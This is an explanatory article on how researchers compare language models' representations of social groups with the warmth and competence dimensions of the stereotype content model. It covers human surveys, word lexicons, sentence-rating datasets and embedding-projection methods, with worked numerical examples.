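# Recovering the warmth and competence dimensions of stereotypes from language models

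## The stereotype content model and what it means for a language model to match it

The stereotype content model (SCM) is a theory in social psychology that uses two dimensions, warmth and competence, to describe stereotypes of groups as different as housewives, rich people and welfare recipients. Warmth is how good or ill people believe a group's intentions are, and competence is how able they believe the group is to act on those intentions. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) presented the theory with supporting American surveys. The SCM is now probably the most widely used framework for research on stereotypes.

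Since 2021, researchers have looked for the same two dimensions in language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from very large amounts of human text, so they may reproduce any stereotypes the text carries from the people who wrote it. Researchers compare the models with the human surveys, so interpreting the results requires knowing how psychologists made the surveys, how far they can be trusted, and what would count as a match.

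### Two dimensions, four quadrants

The argument for warmth and competence is that people meeting a stranger first need to know whether the stranger intends to help or harm them, which is warmth. They then need to know whether the stranger is capable of doing so, which is competence, because intent matters little without ability. Fiske and colleagues extended this reasoning from individuals to groups.

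Psychologists have since divided each dimension into two facets. Warmth splits into sociability (being friendly) and morality (being honest), and competence splits into ability (being skilled) and agency, or assertiveness (pushing for what one wants). Nicolas, Bai and Fiske cite evidence in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (2022) that overall impressions of other people follow morality more closely than sociability. A list of warmth words like "friendly" and "outgoing" therefore measures something a little different from a list of warmth words like "honest" and "trustworthy".

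Crossing high and low warmth with high and low competence gives four quadrants. In the American surveys, people admired the middle class as both warm and competent, and looked down on homeless people as neither. The other two quadrants hold mixed stereotypes, with elderly people seen as warm but incompetent and rich people as competent but cold. Fiske and colleagues argued that a compliment to a group is often part of the prejudice against it. Calling a group sweet helps to keep it subordinate, and calling it clever can make it look more threatening. This attention to mixed stereotypes distinguishes the theory from earlier research, which had mostly treated prejudice as plain antipathy and so counted compliments as evidence against it.

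They also proposed an explanation for how groups come to be seen as warm or competent. People infer competence from status. They assume that members of a group with money and prestigious jobs must be competent, partly because they like to think that people get what they deserve. They infer warmth from whether a group competes with others. A group whose gains seem to come at other people's expense looks ill-intentioned, while a group that threatens nobody looks nice. Elderly people have low status but don't seem to compete with anyone, so they are seen as warm but not competent. Welfare recipients also have low status, but many Americans think they take resources from everyone else, so they are seen as lacking warmth as well.

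In the surveys, perceived status correlated very strongly with perceived competence across groups (0.98), while perceived competition correlated moderately and negatively with warmth (−0.64). A correlation of 0.98 is high enough to suggest that the status and competence questions measured the same thing. Fiske and colleagues saw this problem and removed the education item from their status scale after the first study, but the correlation did not change. Averaging explains part of it, because comparing group means smooths out individual disagreement. Calculated separately for each respondent, the correlations averaged 0.88 for status and competence and only −0.31 for competition and warmth.

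Correlations like these can't establish causation, but there is some experimental support for a causal link. *The Stereotype Content Model*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, describes a study in which people read about an invented immigrant group. Participants rated the group as warm if it came from a country with a reputation for cooperation, and as competent if its members had done well economically at home.

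### How Fiske and colleagues drew the map

The best-known version of the human map comes from the second study in the 2002 paper. The researchers first asked a pilot sample which groups society sorts people into, and kept the 21 that at least 15 percent of respondents named. They added four that respondents listed as having very low status. Then 148 students at the University of Massachusetts each rated about half of the groups from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on six competence traits (competent, confident, capable, efficient, intelligent, skillful) and six warmth traits (friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy, warm, good-natured, sincere).

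Fiske and colleagues began each trait question with the words "As viewed by society" and told students that their personal beliefs were of no interest. This was partly to keep politeness from affecting the answers, but it also means that the map shows what people take the shared stereotype to be. Respondents do seem to have answered on that basis. When the researchers compared White women, White men and members of minorities across their larger samples, only 8 percent of 280 tests showed a difference. A chat model that reproduces the map in answer to the same question has therefore reproduced common knowledge about American stereotypes. This result doesn't show whether the stereotypes also shape what the model writes about a job applicant.

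The researchers then averaged the ratings, so that each group became a point on a plane, and ran a cluster analysis, which gathers nearby points together. A first pass merged the closest points step by step, and the researchers stopped just before a merge that would have joined clearly dissimilar clusters. That left five. A second pass assigned each group to one of the five. They had dropped drug dealers beforehand because their warmth score (1.45) was so far below everyone else's, which left 24 groups. Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023), in *STEREOMAP*, reprint the resulting means as the human benchmark for their own ratings from chat models:

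| Groups in the cluster | Competence | Warmth | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asians, educated people, Jews, men, professionals, rich people | 4.29 | 3.23 | Competent, cold |
| Disabled people, elderly people, people with intellectual disabilities | 2.28 | 3.73 | Warm, incompetent |
| Homeless people, poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | Low on both |
| Christians, middle-class people, students, White people, women | 3.78 | 3.79 | High on both |
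| Black people, blue-collar workers, gay men, Hispanics, Muslims, Native Americans, young people | 3.16 | 3.14 | Middle |

The "cold" cluster has a warmth of 3.23, which is above the scale's midpoint of 3 and slightly above the warmth of the nondescript cluster in the bottom row. Weighting each cluster by its number of groups gives an average warmth of about 3.28 for all 24 groups. The cluster is therefore low in warmth by 0.05 if the dividing line is the average, and high in warmth if the line is the midpoint. Fiske and colleagues conceded that warmth separated the groups less than competence did (the cluster means span 1.37 points on warmth and 2.32 on competence). They based their case instead on the cluster scoring much higher on competence than on warmth, and lower on warmth than the clusters at the warm end. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but anyone checking a language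 model's quadrants still has to choose where to draw the line, and the result can depend on that choice.

A group can also land in the middle cluster because its label averages two different stereotypes, which makes the group seem to have none. The first study asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people. The professionals fell in the same cluster as rich people, while poor Black people fell in the same cluster as welfare recipients. The label a researcher uses in a prompt can therefore affect the result as much as anything inside the language model.

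Each quadrant also goes with its own emotions and behaviour. In a further survey of 55 students, groups high on both dimensions drew admiration, and warm but incompetent groups drew pity. Competent but cold groups drew envy along with a good deal of admiration. Groups low on both drew more contempt than any other groups, but they drew even more pity than contempt, which Fiske and colleagues had not predicted. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick added behaviour to the model in 2007. As Jeoung and colleagues summarise their findings, people tend to help admired groups both actively and passively, and to both attack and neglect despised groups. They tend to cooperate passively with envied groups but actively harm them, and to actively help pitied groups but also neglect them.

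Human ratings also place some groups differently from one survey to another. The W. W. Norton chapter includes a map from that later work, based on ratings by a representative sample of American adults. It places housewives at about 3.8 on competence and 4.0 on warmth, well inside the admired quadrant, whereas the Massachusetts respondents in the first study of 2002 had grouped them with elderly people. Black professionals have moved from competent-but-cold to admired, White people have moved the other way, and feminists have dropped from competent-but-cold to low on both dimensions. Some of these differences may come from the change of sample and some from the change in the list of groups, since clusters depend on which other groups are in the survey. A language model that places housewives among the admired groups would therefore match the later survey but not the first.

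### Rival dimensions and doubts about the scales

Fiske and colleagues chose their two dimensions in advance, on theoretical grounds. In 2016 Alex Koch and others published a rival that came out of the opposite procedure, the agency-beliefs-communion (ABC) model. They had people arrange a large set of groups in space, with similar groups close together, and then worked out which dimensions best explained the arrangement. The best candidates were socioeconomic status, which Koch and his co-authors call agency, and beliefs, running from progressive to traditional. Communion, the third dimension, is close to warmth. (The vocabulary is unfortunate: agency in the ABC model means status, while agency in the SCM is the assertive facet of competence.)

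The SCM has no counterpart to beliefs. It does include status, as the cause of competence, but the two correlate at 0.98, so it may be hard to tell which of them a study has found. A language model's competence score could likewise reflect little more than how often a group appears in text near words about money and jobs.

The two camps disagreed most about whether people spontaneously use warmth to tell groups apart. Proponents of both theories eventually wrote a joint paper on the dispute. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2020), in *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, connect the dispute to how much people agree about where groups stand. If warmth is a personal matter, then an average warmth rating hides a lot of disagreement, and a language model has a less settled target for warmth than for competence.

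Nicolas and colleagues avoided the argument over two or three dimensions by letting people describe groups in their own words, in four studies with 1,470 participants. Much of what people wrote concerned warmth and competence, but plenty concerned health, appearance or deviance, which neither theory covers. The same work introduced a distinction between direction and representativeness that is important for language models. Direction is whether people see a group as high or low on a dimension. Representativeness is how much of what they say about the group concerns that dimension at all. Farmers and Christians may both get high ratings for warmth and competence, and so have the same direction on both. But if people describe Christians mostly with words about warmth and farmers mostly with words about competence, the two stereotypes are different. Unlike a rating from 1 to 5, which captures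 only direction, free descriptions capture both. They also predicted people's attitudes towards groups better than rating scales did alone, partly because of representativeness.

Other critics accept the two dimensions but question the scales. *Universal Dimensions of Individuals' Perception* (Halkias and Diamantopoulos, 2020) re-examines the 1999 study in which Fiske and colleagues first selected their traits. In that study, 42 students each rated 17 groups on 27 traits. That is 459 judgements per student, and 42 students are far too few for the factor analysis that followed. Some of the traits are also ambiguous. "Competitive" can mean highly qualified, which belongs under competence, or aggressive, which belongs under warmth. Halkias and Diamantopoulos also object that the traits changed from study to study without explanation. This is a bit harsh, since the 2002 paper does say that "competitive"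 and "independent" were dropped because they tied the competence scale to perceived competition. Their broader criticism of the scales still holds, and they present it as a criticism of the measurement, not of the SCM itself.

Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) made the most extensive check in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, re-analysing 107 published datasets with 31,673 English- and German-speaking respondents. The scales were reliable on average, meaning that people answered the items within each scale consistently. But when each rated group was tested separately, the answers fell into the expected warmth and competence factors in only about 35 percent of 1,093 cases. The researchers also tested whether the scales worked the same way for different groups, which is strictly a precondition for comparing one group's average with another's. If people are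 slower to call a politician "sincere" than a nurse, even when they think both equally warm, the two averages will differ for reasons unrelated to warmth. Only about 11 percent of cases passed this test.

Friehs and colleagues say that this doesn't invalidate all SCM research, and the broad pattern of the map recurred across samples in 2002. Some direct evidence also suggests that the choice of traits matters little for comparisons with language models. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) compares ratings of seven groups by 97 people and three chat models, then repeats the analysis using only traits that Halkias and Diamantopoulos had judged sound. The relation between human and model ratings hardly changed. But seven is a small number of groups, and dropping bad traits doesn't fix a scale that works differently for different groups. It seems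 fair to treat large gaps on the human map as real and to be sceptical of small ones, such as the 0.05 above.

### Three levels of recovery

A language model represents words as embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors), often several hundred long. In a static embedding, each word has one fixed vector, which a program learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Modern language models learn mainly by predicting the next word or a missing one, and they compute contextual embeddings, in which the vector for "bank" depends on the sentence around it. Chat models are trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers can look for warmth and competence in fixed word vectors, in the vectors inside a running model, or in what the model writes. With vectors, they usually draw an axis from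 words such as "cold" and "hostile" to words such as "warm" and "friendly" and see where other words fall along it.

Studies that report recovering these dimensions can mean different things by success. At the word level, success means that single words fall on the correct side of an axis, with "trustworthy" on the warm side and "cruel" on the cold side. This tests the measuring instrument and involves no social groups. A program could pass just by having learned what English adjectives mean.

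A language model succeeds at the order level if it ranks social groups in the same order as people do on warmth and on competence. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, rho. With n groups and no ties, rho equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a group's ranks in the two lists. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Because rho depends only on ranks, adding a point to every score does not change it.

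To match at the quadrant level, a language model has to place groups in the same quadrants as the human map does. This is closest to what the SCM is about, since the SCM links emotions and behaviours to quadrants. It also requires a dividing line between high and low on each dimension.

A language model can do perfectly at the order level and badly at the quadrant level. Take four invented groups, with scores from 1 to 5 and the dividing line at 3:

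| Group | People: competence, warmth | Human quadrant | Language model: competence, warmth | Model's quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4, 2.2 | Competent, cold | 4.6, 3.3 | High on both |
| B | 2.0, 4.2 | Warm, incompetent | 3.4, 4.3 | High on both |
| C | 1.8, 2.0 | Low on both | 3.2, 3.1 | High on both |
| D | 4.0, 4.4 | High on both | 4.3, 4.5 | High on both |

People and the model both rank the groups A, D, B, C on competence and D, B, A, C on warmth, so rho is 1 on each dimension. But the model places all four groups in the admired quadrant, where people place only D.

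Drawing the line at the average of the model's own scores can correct for generous scoring, but not always. In this example, the averages are about 3.9 for competence and 3.8 for warmth, and all four groups return to their human quadrants. But suppose the model had given A a warmth of 4.1 and C a warmth of 2.3. The order and the average would be the same, but A would now be above the average and count as admired. Using the median instead would return A to its human quadrant, but it would also classify half of all groups as cold, whatever their scores.

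Some chat models do score groups this generously. In the ratings Ostrow and Lopez collected, the human averages fell between 2 and 4, and the chat models' averages fell between 3 and 4. The models' ranking of the groups agreed strongly with the human ranking on competence and moderately on warmth. But if 3 were the cutoff between low and high, no group would count as cold or incompetent in the models' ratings.

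Agreement on quadrants is also limited as evidence, because some quadrants are easier to get right than others. In the 2002 survey, warmth and competence were somewhat correlated (roughly 0.4 across the cluster means, weighted by size). A score that measured only whether people write good or bad things about a group would therefore correlate with both human dimensions, and it would place the middle class and the homeless correctly. But it would give elderly people and rich people middling scores on both dimensions, when they belong in the mixed quadrants. A study can show that it has found two dimensions by placing such groups correctly.

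## Word lists that define warmth and competence

To look for warmth and competence in a language model, researchers must first decide which words count as warm, cold, competent or incompetent. Many take these words from the stereotype dictionary in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2021). They can use a short list of seed words to define the ends of an axis among word vectors, or use the full lists to score what a model writes about a group. With either method, faults in the lists carry over into the results.

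### From 341 seed words to 14,449 words

Psychologists already used dictionaries to count words in text, but these often covered only one end of a dimension. One widely used list included "friend" and "friendly" but not "enemy" or "unfriendly". Nicolas and colleagues gathered the words that earlier studies had used to measure sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness, as well as status, politics and religion, and added each word's opposite where it was missing. This gave them 341 seed words, each with a dimension and a direction, high or low. A high word can still be unflattering, as "aggressive" is for assertiveness. The researchers also chose the relevant sense of each word, so "warm" meant friendly rather than heated.

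The researchers then asked 201 Americans for ten words about each of five groups. The seed words matched only 20 percent of the answers; for example, they included "thief" but not "robber".

To fill the gaps, the researchers used WordNet, a database that links the senses of English words to their synonyms, opposites and more specific terms. A program starts from the chosen sense of each seed word and collects the words linked to it. In an example from the documentation for SADCAT, the software that accompanies the dictionary, three seed words about wine expand to 102 words. The researchers also added lists for topics that the theories didn't cover, such as health and appearance. The resulting 28 lists contain 14,449 words and matched 77 percent of the original answers and 84 percent of the answers from a new sample. Those figures are for all 28 lists, so an answer about someone's health counts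 as a match even though it doesn't describe warmth or competence.

The lists come in different lengths, depending on the version and on how researchers clean it. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, and Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, both worked from the same dictionary, but Schuster and colleagues counted only the words added to the seeds:

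| Facet | Nicolas and colleagues: high / low | Fraser and colleagues: high / low | Schuster and colleagues: high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | 505 / 430 | 482 / 423 | 199 / 162 |
| Morality | 477 / 1,865 | 460 / 1,750 | 205 / 635 |
| Ability | 611 / 303 | 579 / 301 | 302 / 160 |
| Agency | 453 / 269 | 444 / 265 | 256 / 113 |

In all three versions, immoral words greatly outnumber moral ones. Fraser and colleagues' seed words were fairly balanced (40 high, 49 low), so most of the imbalance came from WordNet. Perhaps English has more words for kinds of wrongdoing than for kinds of virtue. When the facets in Fraser and colleagues' version are combined, 70 percent of the warmth words indicate low warmth and 64 percent of the competence words indicate high competence.

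Having more cold words than warm ones in the warmth list doesn't necessarily bias a word count, because many of the extra words, such as "henchman", are rarely used to describe groups. But the imbalance matters when researchers use the list as a test, because a method that labeled every word cold would get 70 percent right without distinguishing warm words from cold ones.

### How well the lists agree with people

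Nicolas and colleagues report very high internal consistency, with Cronbach's alpha above 0.9 for nearly every list. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because alpha approaches 1 as a list gets longer. For k words with an average similarity of r, alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The average similarity was 0.177 between words from the same list and 0.097 between words from different lists, and a list of 1,000 words would have an alpha of about 0.99 at either value. The difference between the two similarities is better evidence that the words in each list are related.

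Human judgements are a more direct check. In one study, 245 people rated how well various themes fitted six words drawn at random from a list, on a scale from 1 to 6. For example, words from the ability list scored 3.77 for ability and 2.73 for morality. The sociability and assertiveness lists were less distinct. Sociability words scored 3.69 for sociability and 3.46 for emotion, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

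In another study, 251 people described groups in their own words and then rated the same groups on scales. The dictionary's scores for the descriptions correlated with the ratings at 0.36 for warmth and 0.30 for competence. These correlations are modest, but they come from matching each person's few words with that person's ratings, and averaging over many people should remove some of the noise.

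The researchers also tested the dictionary on 500 obituaries. Its scores for the four facets of warmth and competence correlated with the judgements of two human coders, from 0.26 for morality to 0.39 for ability. Obituaries are a hard test because they rarely contain anything negative about the person. The coders also agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any method could have matched them.

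### Counting the words in one description

The 2021 paper scores a word 1 if it is high on the dimension and −1 if it is low, then averages over the words that the list contains. With H high words and L low words, the average is (H − L)/(H + L).

Suppose someone describes fishermen as "friendly", "honest", "modest", "cold", "not selfish" and "bearded", using "cold" to mean that they work in freezing weather. The description is invented, but the labels for its warmth words come from Fraser and colleagues. "Modest" is not among the seed words, and "bearded" is unrelated to warmth.

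| Method | Warm | Cold | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed words only | friendly, honest | cold, selfish | 0 |
| Full list | friendly, honest, modest | cold, selfish | 0.20 |
| Full list, negation corrected | friendly, honest, modest, not selfish | cold | 0.60 |
| Full list, negation and sense corrected | friendly, honest, modest, not selfish | none | 1.00 |

A human reader would find nothing cold in this description, but plain counting with the full list gives it only 0.20. Choosing the right sense of "cold" when building the dictionary doesn't help, because the count matches spellings, not senses. Nicolas and colleagues acknowledge these problems and give the example of "setup", which is in the morality list because it can mean framing someone for a crime, but more often means an arrangement of equipment.

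SADCAT's *Text Coding Example Guide* recommends a different formula for longer texts. It subtracts the number of low words from the number of high words and divides by all the words in the text, including those missing from the list. The guide also offers an optional step that deletes common function words, and standard lists of these include "not". After this step, the example would have six words left and score 1/6, or about 0.17. Adding six words about boats would halve the score, even though the person's opinion of fishermen hadn't changed. The formula therefore mixes direction with representativeness. A score of 0 can mean either that warm and cold words balanced out or that the text had neither, whereas the original formula treats a text with no matching words as missing data.

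Both formulas also give every word the same weight. "Brother" is in the high sociability list, so it adds as much warmth as "friendly". "Slightly dishonest" counts the same as "extremely dishonest".

Collecting more text helps with some of these errors, but not with errors that are more common for some groups than others. If people often mention cold weather when they talk about fishermen, and the word list counts "cold" as unfriendly, fishermen will look unfriendly however many descriptions a researcher collects.

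### Ratings in place of plus and minus

A newer approach is to ask people how warm each word is. In *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) collected ratings of about 26,000 English words for trust (close to the morality facet) and sociability, each on a scale from −3 to 3. The words came from an existing list, with the most emotionally neutral ones removed. The raters were native English speakers recruited online, and about 69 percent lived in the United States. Mohammad discarded all ratings from anyone who got more than a fifth of the check questions wrong, which left an average of about 11 ratings per word for trust and 8 for sociability.

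To test reliability, Mohammad repeatedly split the ratings into two random halves and compared the resulting scores. The rank correlations averaged 0.94 for trust and 0.97 for sociability. A downloadable version, *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon*, also includes about 5,000 phrases.

A rated scale separates strong words from weak ones and lets a word be neutral. It can also distinguish near-synonyms, such as "skinny" and "slender", which an automatic expansion may treat alike. It makes tests of language models stricter, because researchers can check whether a method ranks thousands of words in the same order as people do, not just whether it gets the sign right.

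But high reliability only means that another set of raters would give similar answers, and some of the answers are odd. Raters scored many inanimate objects as moderately unsociable, so a text about tools or buildings could look cold for that reason alone. "Birdbrain" is an insult to someone's intelligence, yet it scored −2.62 for trust, which suggests that some raters were responding to how unpleasant a word was. Mohammad's warmth score is whichever of the trust and sociability scores is further from zero, so "birdbrain" gets −2.62 for warmth too.

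The competence scores come from separate ratings of dominance (how much control or power a word suggests), which is closer to agency than to ability.

Mohammad also used the lexicon to count words in American and Canadian posts on X from 2015 to 2021, subtracting the percentage of cold words from the percentage of warm ones. The average post scored 0.50 for warmth and 0.14 for competence, where 0 is an even balance. A cutoff of zero would make most groups look warm, so Mohammad used the average as the line between high and low. Posts containing "elderly" scored high in warmth but low in competence, as the SCM predicts, and posts containing "muslim", "jew" or "immigrant" scored low in warmth. These scores describe the posts and not necessarily the writers' opinions of the groups, since a post condemning an attack on immigrants may also be full of cold words.

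In July 2026, Żuk, Chęciński and colleagues published a second set of warmth and competence ratings, covering 2,650 Polish words, in the paper *Relations of social cognition with affective states*. The raters were 948 psychology students, 774 of them women, who used sliders from 0 to 100. Each word received about 29 ratings per dimension, and reliability was again high (0.95 for warmth and 0.93 for competence).

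The instructions for these ratings are a little worrying because they build in the idea that competent people are cold. They described the competent end of the slider with "aloof" and "arrogant" as well as "intelligent", and the warm end with "naive" as well as "helpful". Even so, warmth and competence correlated at 0.67 across words. When Żuk and colleagues split the words at the median of each dimension, only 27 percent were high on one and low on the other, compared with the 50 percent expected if the dimensions were unrelated. Relatively few words in this database therefore express a mixed stereotype by themselves.

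### Ratings of whole sentences

Word ratings can't show whom a sentence is about. A post calling for Barack Obama to leave the White House and Donald Trump to move in contains the same words whether a researcher is interested in Obama or Trump. In *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) therefore had people rate sentences with respect to a named target. Their dataset, first released in January 2026, has 1,633 pairs of an English sentence and a target, mostly from social media. Between four and seven people rated each pair for trust, sociability and competence on a scale from −3 to 3.

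The targets are four groups (women, religious people, atheists and climate activists) and three politicians. About 70 percent of the pairs involve the politicians, so the dataset mainly tests the reading of political opinion and only partly the reading of stereotypes.

People agreed much less about sentences than about words. Split-half reliability was 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters beyond chance, was only 0.30 for competence. Raters sometimes found competence in an insult. For example, a post calling Hillary Clinton a lying, conniving cheat scored −3 for trust but +1 for competence.

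Ayesh and colleagues tested six language models on part of the dataset, along with BERTweet, a smaller model that they trained on another part. Every model matched the exact rating less than half of the time. The best results were 43 percent for trust (GPT-4o), 46 percent for sociability (BERTweet) and 36 percent for competence (BERTweet). The newest model, GPT-5.2, reached 28 percent on competence without examples, barely above the 24 percent for always giving the most common answer.

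Most errors were small, however. GPT-4o was within one point of the human rating 91 percent of the time for trust, 92 percent for sociability and 80 percent for competence. Ayesh and colleagues also had the models choose between low, neutral and high. The best scores on this task were 86 percent for trust, 83 percent for sociability and 74 percent for competence. On competence, BERTweet again beat every prompted model. Giving the prompted models examples often made them worse, partly because they took sarcasm literally or defaulted to "neutral".

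Ayesh and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty with these judgements. That seems right for competence, but people find it difficult too. On the same three labels, pairs of raters agreed only 52 percent of the time for competence and 63 percent for trust and sociability. The models had an easier target because they were compared with an average of several raters, which is steadier than any one rater. Even so, the uncertainty in the labels must explain part of the low score. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so newer models may do better than these figures suggest.

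### Lists in languages other than English

The stereotype dictionary, *Words of Warmth* and the sentence dataset are all in English. SADCAT includes a Spanish version of the dictionary, which Nicolas and colleagues made with BabelNet, a database that connects WordNet's senses to words in other languages. Translating senses rather than words should avoid some mistakes, such as describing a warm person with a Spanish word for temperature, but the researchers call this version preliminary because they had not yet validated it. Any imbalance in the English lists would also carry over to it.

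Żuk and colleagues provide Polish ratings for both warmth and competence. For Dutch and German, Mohammad points to published dominance ratings, which could substitute for competence ratings but don't cover warmth. Mohammad names warmth lists for more languages as future work. Researchers studying other languages will usually have to translate an English list or ask the model directly, and a translated list may miss what speakers of that language consider warm.

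## Projecting static word embeddings onto warmth and competence axes

Researchers can use an axis in a static embedding to score any word that has a vector, including the name of a group, while a word list covers only the words it contains. Fraser and colleagues developed the best-known method for drawing such axes by adapting a technique called polar projection.

Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) had developed the technique in *The POLAR Framework* to make word vectors readable, since the individual numbers in a vector mean nothing to a person. Psychologists have long asked people to place a concept between two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and Mathew and colleagues did the same with word vectors. They drew one axis for each of 1,468 pairs of opposites and re-expressed every word by its position on those axes. Fraser and colleagues needed only two axes, and they had a set of seed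 words for each end of an axis instead of a single word, so they averaged each set first.

### From seed words to two coordinates

The calculation has four steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Average the vectors of the 74 warm seed words, average the vectors of the 81 cold ones, and subtract the cold average from the warm average. The result, **w**, points from cold to warm.
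3. Do the same with the 68 competent and 60 incompetent seed words. The result, **c**, points from incompetent to competent.
4. For any other word, with vector **v**, find the numbers a and b that bring a**w** + b**c** as close as possible to **v**. The word's warmth is a, and its competence is b.

Subtracting cancels whatever the two sets have in common. For example, warm and cold seed words are mostly adjectives that describe people, a shared feature that carries no information about warmth.

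Fraser and colleagues write the last step as a change of basis. They stack **w** and **c** as the two rows of a matrix D and compute (Dᵀ)⁻¹**v**. Mathew and colleagues explain that the inverse symbol stands for the Moore–Penrose generalized inverse. Dᵀ has no ordinary inverse because it has hundreds of rows and only two columns, and only square matrices can have one. When the two axes are not parallel, the expression equals (DDᵀ)⁻¹D**v**, which gives the closest fit described in step 4.

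A positive value of a means warm and a negative value means cold, so zero divides high from low. The position of this zero point depends on the seed words and the embedding. Unlike an average or a median, it doesn't move when researchers add groups to the study.

### When the axes overlap

A simpler way to score a word is to take the dot product of its vector with each axis (multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results). Because the word vectors have length 1, the dot product of a word's vector **v** with the warmth axis **w** equals the word's average cosine similarity to the warm seed words minus its average cosine similarity to the cold ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

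If the two axes are at right angles, dot products and coordinates always have the same signs, and so give the same quadrant. If the axes overlap, they may not. Take an invented embedding with only two dimensions, a warmth axis of (1, 0), a competence axis of (0.6, 0.8) and a word at (0.3, 0.8):

| Method | Warmth | Competence | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products | 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82 | High on both |
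| Coordinates | −0.3 | 1.0 | Competent, cold |

The coordinates are correct, since −0.3 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.8). The warmth coordinate is negative because the competence axis points partly in the warmth direction. Moving one unit along the competence axis adds 0.6 in that direction, but the word's vector has only 0.3, so the warmth coordinate must be −0.3.

If the warmth and competence axes have length 1 and their dot product is r, a word whose dot products with them are p and q has a warmth coordinate of (p − rq)/(1 − r²). This coordinate is negative whenever p is less than rq. It measures whether a word is warmer than expected from its competence, whereas p measures whether the word is closer to warm words than to cold ones.

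The choice between dot products and coordinates can greatly change how words are distributed across the two dimensions. Suppose that word vectors pointed evenly in every direction of the plane in the example. Dot products would then place about 70 percent of words high on both dimensions or low on both, while coordinates would place only about 30 percent there. The correlation between warmth and competence across words would be 0.6 with dot products and −0.6 with coordinates. Mixed stereotypes distinguish the SCM from a simple scale of good and bad, so the choice of formula could make an embedding appear to support the theory or contradict it.

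Real axes probably overlap somewhat. "Friendly" and "intelligent" are both compliments, and warmth and competence also rose together in the Polish word ratings by Żuk and colleagues. For comparison with surveys, dot products seem more natural, because a respondent who rates a group as friendly doesn't first subtract how capable it seems. With dot products, though, general approval raises both scores. Fraser and colleagues used coordinates, while the studies of group names described below used cosine similarities, which behave like dot products, so their quadrants aren't directly comparable.

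### The test on single words

Fraser and colleagues first checked their axes against the full stereotype dictionary. They removed the seed words and any word missing from at least one of five ready-made embeddings, which left 3,159 words. They counted a word as correctly placed if it fell on the side of the axis that matched its label.

| Embedding | Warmth: % correct | Competence: % correct |
|---|---|---|
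| FastText, web pages | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| FastText, Wikipedia and news | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| word2vec, Google News | 80.2 | 72.6 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 72.8 | 74.2 |

The choice of embedding affects accuracy. On warmth, the Twitter vectors did little better than the roughly 70 percent accuracy that comes from labelling every word cold. The best embedding, trained on 600 billion words and word fragments from the web, did much better, and Fraser and colleagues used it for the rest of their work.

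Even 85 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Most of the dictionary was derived from the seed words, so many of the test words are closely related to the words that define the axes. Each word is also labeled on only one dimension, so the word in the example above would count as competent under either formula, and the test would not check its warmth.

### Placing groups by the words people write about them

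The group test used StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypical words that American crowd-workers wrote for named groups. Fraser and colleagues chose 24 groups that psychologists had already studied and took the expected quadrants from that research. For each group, they averaged the vectors of the crowd-workers' words and projected the average onto the two axes. They left out words that named a demographic category, such as "black", and words whose cosine distance from the group's average was above 0.6.

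Sixteen of the 24 groups, or 67 percent, fell in the expected quadrant. Nurses and psychologists came out as warm and competent, managers as competent but cold, grandfathers as warm but incompetent, and Hispanic people as low in both warmth and competence.

Some of the mismatches with earlier research are hard to attribute to the projection. Earlier surveys had placed Arabs low on both dimensions, but the method placed them as competent and cold. The crowd-workers had written words such as "violent", "dangerous" and "terrorist", and Fraser and colleagues suggest that these imply an ability to carry out one's goals. This fits the SCM's definition of competence fairly well, even if it isn't what survey respondents have in mind when they rate a group as "capable" or "intelligent". The method also missed the expected quadrant for "gentleman", which was competent but cold. That expectation came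 from research on men in general, while the crowd-workers described gentlemen as "polite", "respectful" and "considerate", so the method was probably right about gentlemen.

Some of the hits may also depend on how strict the filter is. For grandfathers, it discarded "wise", which crowd-workers had written four times, as well as "smart" and "hero". It kept "old" (eight times), "feeble", "antiquated", "boring", "stubborn" and "kind". It also discarded "slow", so it didn't remove only compliments, but a looser threshold might have made grandfathers look more competent. Fraser and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 by judgement and acknowledge that it sometimes removes a second, coherent stereotype. Their example is the police, whom some crowd-workers described as corrupt and racist and others as strong and heroic.

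The more important limitation is that the calculation never used the group names. Fraser and colleagues left them out deliberately, because embeddings are known to contain biases about groups and they wanted to study the stereotypes that people express. The 67 percent therefore shows that the crowd-workers' stereotypes resembled those in earlier surveys, and that the embedding represents the meaning of words like "polite" well enough for the method to detect the resemblance. It provides almost no evidence about what the embedding contains about any group, because an embedding with no vector for "Arab" or "nurse" would have produced the same figure.

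### From words to sentences

People mostly express stereotypes in sentences, so Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2022), in *Computational Modeling of Stereotype Content in Text*, replaced each seed adjective with a sentence such as "These people are always friendly". Instead of word vectors, they used sentence embeddings, in which a language model represents each sentence as one vector, and they kept the rest of the method the same.

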